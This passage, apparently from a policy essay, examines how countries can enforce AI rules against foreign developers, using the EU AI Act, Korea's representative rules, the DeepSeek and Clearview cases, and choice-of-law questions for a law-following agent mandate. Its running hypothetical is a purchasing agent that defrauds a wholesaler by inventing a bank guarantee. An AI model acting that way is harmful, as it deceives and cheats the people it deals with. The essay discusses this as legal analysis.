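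Suppose the software firm in the fraud example is in Singapore. If it sells its purchasing agent to a retailer in Lyon, it has a European customer to lose. If the retailer is also in Singapore and only the cheated wholesaler is in Rotterdam, the firm may have nothing in Europe that an authority could take.

### The EU AI Act abroad

The AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A Singapore firm, for example, comes under the Act as soon as it sells an AI system to a customer in Lyon. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the Act also covers foreign companies if their system's output is used in the EU.

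If the retailer is in Singapore, whether the Act applies depends on what "used" means. The wholesaler in Rotterdam read the agent's false message and acted on it, so an authority could argue that it used the output. But the Act's preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU and gives the example of a European company that hands work to a foreign contractor's AI. A lie in a negotiation fits that description poorly. Even if the authority won the argument, it would achieve little, because the Act has few rules for purchasing agents.

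Foreign providers of general-purpose models must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps the technical documentation and answers the AI Office. Providers of open-weight models without systemic risk are exempt. Foreign providers of high-risk systems will also have to appoint a representative when the rules for those systems take effect. A model provider's representative must resign, and tell the AI Office why, if it has reason to think the provider is breaking its duties. This rule is useful because it alerts the AI Office to possible breaches.

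Foreign providers' duty to appoint a representative for their models is in force, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A representative makes an order easier to deliver but not easier to enforce, since the representative usually controls neither the model nor the provider's money. The AI Office can inspect premises on its own authority only within the EU, so it would need American consent to enter an office in San Francisco. If a company there refuses to answer, the AI Office has to rely on fines and on the company's wish to keep selling in Europe.

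### South Korea's domestic representatives

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, as the lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*. If the cheated wholesaler were in Busan, the Korean act would be easier to apply than the European one.

A foreign AI company without an office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of several tests. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the main ones are:

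- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of a million Korean users a day in the last three months of the year

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that these tests exempt all but the largest technology companies. That seems too harsh, since a fairly small firm can earn $6.6 million from AI. But a fraudster's agent with few users and no declared revenue would meet none of the tests.

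The representative files safety reports, asks the ministry whether a system counts as "high-impact", and checks that the company's documents are accurate. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the law treats the breach as the company's own.

A foreign company that fails to appoint a representative in South Korea faces a flat fine of 20 million won, or about $14,000. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, this is 0.002% of a year's revenue. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the ministry's power to suspend a service that threatens safety, which should worry a company with Korean customers much more. The ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths.

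Only Anthropic had completed the procedure for reporting a domestic representative by 7 August 2026, according to the ZDNet Korea article *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026). Google had applied and was correcting its paperwork, and OpenAI had not finished. These companies had little reason to hurry, and they were probably not defying the ministry, since they already talked to it informally.

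It also matters whom a company appoints, because a law firm can accept a letter but cannot change the service and has none of the company's assets. South Korea's privacy law has a similar rule, and the privacy regulator found that 16 foreign companies with Korean subsidiaries, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had instead appointed a law firm or another separate company. Since October 2025 the privacy law has required such companies to name the subsidiary. A May 2026 bill would also give subsidiaries priority under the AI Basic Act.

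Korea's competition regulator is applying the same idea to online shopping. Lee (2026) reports in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* that large foreign platforms, including OpenAI, have until 21 January 2027 to name a representative.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In January 2025, millions of people downloaded a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 28 January, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked the company how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that EU data-protection law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores.

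The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that two days after officials made their request, DeepSeek's app had gone but its website still worked for people who already had accounts. The Garante concluded that EU law applied because DeepSeek was serving people in Italy, and ordered it to stop processing their data immediately. One of the violations was that DeepSeek had no EU representative. The Garante threatened fines and criminal penalties, but the order was addressed to two companies in Beijing.

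DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. In February it appointed local legal representatives and admitted it had partly neglected the country's privacy law, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. The privacy regulator recommended a suspension, and DeepSeek accepted. New downloads stopped on the evening of 15 February, as The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* reports, but the website stayed open.

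The regulator then found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' prompts to Volcano, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner ByteDance, without the users' consent. It recommended that DeepSeek delete this data, publish a privacy policy in Korean and appoint a domestic representative. Recommendations like these count as an official correction order if the company accepts them within ten days, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek could decide for itself when it had done enough to resume downloads.

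The app returned on 28 April with a Korean privacy policy and a way for users to keep their data out of training. However, The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* quotes an official who could not yet confirm that the data sent to Volcano had been deleted.

South Korea obtained more compliance from DeepSeek than Italy did, although neither regulator could seize anything in Beijing. The most likely reason is that DeepSeek wanted to keep its Korean users but was willing, or at least said it was willing, to give up Italy. Even South Korea's regulator could read the new privacy policy but could not inspect servers in China. This would be a bigger problem under a law-following mandate, because an authority cannot see how a foreign developer trained its agent, even though it can test the agent from outside.

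### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and charges police and security agencies to search them. It has no known office or assets in the EU and denies having customers there. Several European authorities have fined it for using people's faces without a legal basis.

| Country | Fine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid as of April 2025 |
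| UK, May 2022 | £7.5 million | Clearview is contesting it |
| Greece, July 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid as of April 2025 |
| France, October 2022 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for sending no proof of compliance | Unpaid as of April 2025 |
| Netherlands, September 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more if violations continued | Unpaid as of April 2025 |

The payment record comes from an investigation by two newsrooms, reported in Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025). Greece's consulate in New York tried to deliver the Greek decision, but nobody from Clearview came to collect the document. Greek officials had chosen the maximum fine for its symbolic weight and did not expect Clearview to pay. The Dutch authority did not expect payment either, according to DutchNews.nl (2024).

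No treaty obliges American courts to collect these fines. According to a 2021 study for the EU's data-protection board, many countries treat a foreign regulator's fine as public law, which they do not enforce for one another. European authorities have had more success with Google, Amazon and Meta, which have businesses in the EU. The same should be true of the largest AI developers. Fines against a small foreign developer with no European customers would be as hard to collect as those against Clearview.

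Clearview challenged the British fine and the order that came with it. A lower tribunal decided in 2023 that the UK's Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction over the company, but the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025. British data-protection law covers foreign companies whose use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The Upper Tribunal read this broadly in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). Automated collecting and sorting can count as monitoring even if no human is watching, and a company can be covered because of monitoring that its customers do. The tribunal also rejected Clearview's argument that its work for foreign governments put it outside the law.

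The judges ruled only on whether the law applied and sent the case back for a decision on the fine. Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). No judgment appears to have followed by early December.

If the broad reading survives, legislators could copy it in a mandate that covers foreign developers, including the firm in Singapore, because of what their customers' agents do to local people. But the wholesaler would still have to find a way to collect.

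Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview maintains a deletion order could end its business. Its former chief executive has said that a photograph does not reveal whether someone is French, so the company cannot delete only French people's data. If that is true, one country's order could in practice apply to the whole database.

Some Europeans are now pursuing Clearview's managers. The Dutch authority has investigated whether the company's directors are personally liable, and the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in October 2025. A company can keep its assets out of Europe more easily than its managers can avoid ever travelling there. No conviction has been reported, and prosecutors would still have to prove what each manager did.

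### Controlling access to the market

An authority that cannot force a foreign company to obey may still be able to make it harder for the company to do business in the country.

| Lever | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | Apple or Google stops offering the app in one country | Websites and copies already on phones |
| Payment services | Banks and card companies stop passing on customers' money | Free services and cryptocurrency |
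| Cloud contracts | A cloud company with a local office stops offering the model | Models on the developer's own servers abroad |
| Public purchasing | The government buys only from developers that accept its tests and courts | Developers that do not want government customers |
| Registration | Local businesses may buy only registered models and agents | Foreign agents with no local customer |

Registration is the most general of these. Under Hadfield's plan to penalise buyers of unregistered models, a foreign developer has to register to sell. The authority can then enforce the rule against the retailer in Lyon, which has a French bank account. The Dutch authority took a similar approach when it warned Dutch organisations that they could face heavy penalties for using Clearview. A mandate could make registration conditional on naming a local representative and posting a bond, so that some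 of the money is already in the country when a fine falls due. To avoid discriminating against foreign companies, the bond should apply to every company without enough local assets, including domestic ones.

How well payment controls work depends on how a service earns its money. Solomon's partner IrpiMedia found face-search sites that operated anonymously from places like Belize and charged in cryptocurrency, so banks could do little about them.

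All these levers work better when the market is large. A developer might give up the Italian market, but few would give up the whole EU. Companies also often apply EU rules worldwide because keeping two versions of a product costs more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It would probably apply to training, since training a second frontier model would be very expensive. It is much less likely to apply to system prompts, because a developer could tell an agent to obey the law in the EU and put sales first everywhere else at almost no cost.

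If both the software firm and the retailer are in Singapore, the firm has no European app, customer or public contract to lose. Its agent can still fill in forms on Dutch websites and send messages to Dutch wholesalers. The wholesalers can best protect themselves by refusing to ship on credit to an agent without a credential from a body they trust, or by asking for a guarantee that a Dutch court would enforce. If the agent commits fraud or breaks into a computer, the police may have better options than a regulator. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the United States and most European countries have joined, lets member countries ask one another to preserve and hand over evidence.

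### Which country's law an agent should follow

Even a developer that wants to comply needs to know whose law its agent should follow. Suppose the user is in Singapore, the server is in Ireland and the wholesaler is in Rotterdam. Inventing a bank guarantee is unlawful in all three places, so the choice of law hardly matters. It matters more if the agent telephones the wholesaler and records the call, because some places let one party record a call secretly and others require everyone's consent.

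California's Supreme Court decided a case like this in 2006, *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney*. Brokers in Georgia, where only one party to a call has to consent to recording, had recorded calls with clients in California, where every party must consent. The court applied California's law but refused damages for past calls, since the firm might reasonably have relied on Georgia's law.

O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal leaves open which laws a mandate should cover, and so whose. Existing law suggests several possible rules:

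- **The server's location.** This is the weakest rule, because a cloud company may move work between countries to save money, and a fraudster could pick a server for its lenient laws.
- **The user's home.** An agent can usually find this out, but the wholesaler would have only the protection of Singapore's law, which Dutch voters cannot change.
- **The place of the harm.** The EU generally uses this rule for civil claims, and South Korea's AI Basic Act is similar. It protects victims best, but an agent may not know where an anonymous website visitor is.
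- **Every law that claims to apply.** The agent would do only what all the countries involved allow.

Requiring AI agents to obey every law would let repressive governments apply their rules abroad. Hong Kong's 2020 national security law covers offences by non-residents who have never been there, and calling for foreign sanctions against Hong Kong can be one of those offences. An agent that obeyed every applicable law might therefore refuse to help a student in Berlin write a leaflet demanding such sanctions. The agent would then be enforcing Hong Kong's law without Hong Kong having to find the student or send the developer an order. Choosing the applicable law by where the harm occurs would not reliably solve this, since Hong Kong could argue that the harm occurred there.

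A better rule comes from extradition law, under which a country usually hands over a suspect only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. Similarly, a mandate could require an agent to follow a foreign law only if the same conduct would be unlawful in the state that imposed the mandate. The student could then have the leaflet, and the wholesaler would still have protection against fraud. However, an agent under an American mandate could ignore European privacy rules that have no American equivalent. That seems acceptable, because European authorities could still enforce those rules themselves against anyone who wanted European customers.

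When two laws differ, an agent can usually satisfy both by following the stricter one. That doesn't work if one law requires what the other forbids. EU law, for example, bars European companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Iran. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earns about half its revenue in the United States, cancelled the contracts of an Iranian bank. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that this prohibition can apply even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply.

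Cancelling those contracts might break European law, and doing nothing might expose the company to American penalties. An agent managing them should explain both risks to its principal and let a human decide. A mandate should not treat an agent as a henchman for carrying out a reasonable decision in a real conflict of laws.

### Treaties and mutual recognition

Existing treaties do little to help regulators collect fines abroad. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 lets courts enforce some foreign civil judgments, but it excludes administrative matters. The 2021 study suggested that regulators make formal agreements with each other and that serious data-protection violations be handled like cross-border crimes. France has reportedly asked the FTC for help with Clearview, but the FTC has no duty to collect a French fine.

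Countries could more easily agree to accept each other's tests. A 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States lets American laboratories test some products, such as telecommunications equipment, against European rules, and lets European laboratories test them against American rules. The AI Act already allows similar arrangements for high-risk systems. Under a law-following mandate, a laboratory in Singapore could test the purchasing agent once for several countries. This would save small developers money and give foreign developers a reason to register.

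Countries could also honour each other's suspensions, but this is riskier. A lenient laboratory might attract the worst agents, and a repressive government might suspend an agent for refusing to censor. A treaty should therefore start with crimes that nearly every country punishes, such as fraud and computer intrusion, and let each country refuse a request that violates basic rights.

In July 2026 China's internet regulator proposed international cooperation on technical standards and connected infrastructure for trusted agents, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). Common standards would help a Dutch wholesaler check a Singaporean agent's identity. But the regulator also polices online speech in China, so other countries may want to limit any agreement to identifiers and leave out rules on what agents may write.

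### American states and federal pre-emption

An American state can often bind developers elsewhere in the country. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. California could probably require every agent sold there to be law-following, provided it treated in-state and out-of-state developers alike.

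An American state also has a better chance than a foreign country of making an American company obey, because courts in other states must generally enforce its civil judgments. In 2022 Clearview, then based in New York, settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing to stop selling database access to most private companies anywhere in the United States, a much larger concession than any European regulator has obtained.

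Congress could take away much of this power through pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. A bipartisan House bill introduced on 23 July 2026 would set a single national standard for transparency, audits and reporting of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. A state rule about agents that commit ordinary fraud might survive it. The House discussion draft from June is a greater threat to a state mandate. Its three-year bar on state laws about model development would probably stop states from requiring developers to train models to follow the law, but it might not stop them from imposing a duty on businesses that use agents.

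Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal them. States can continue to enforce their laws until Congress acts or a court rules against a particular law.
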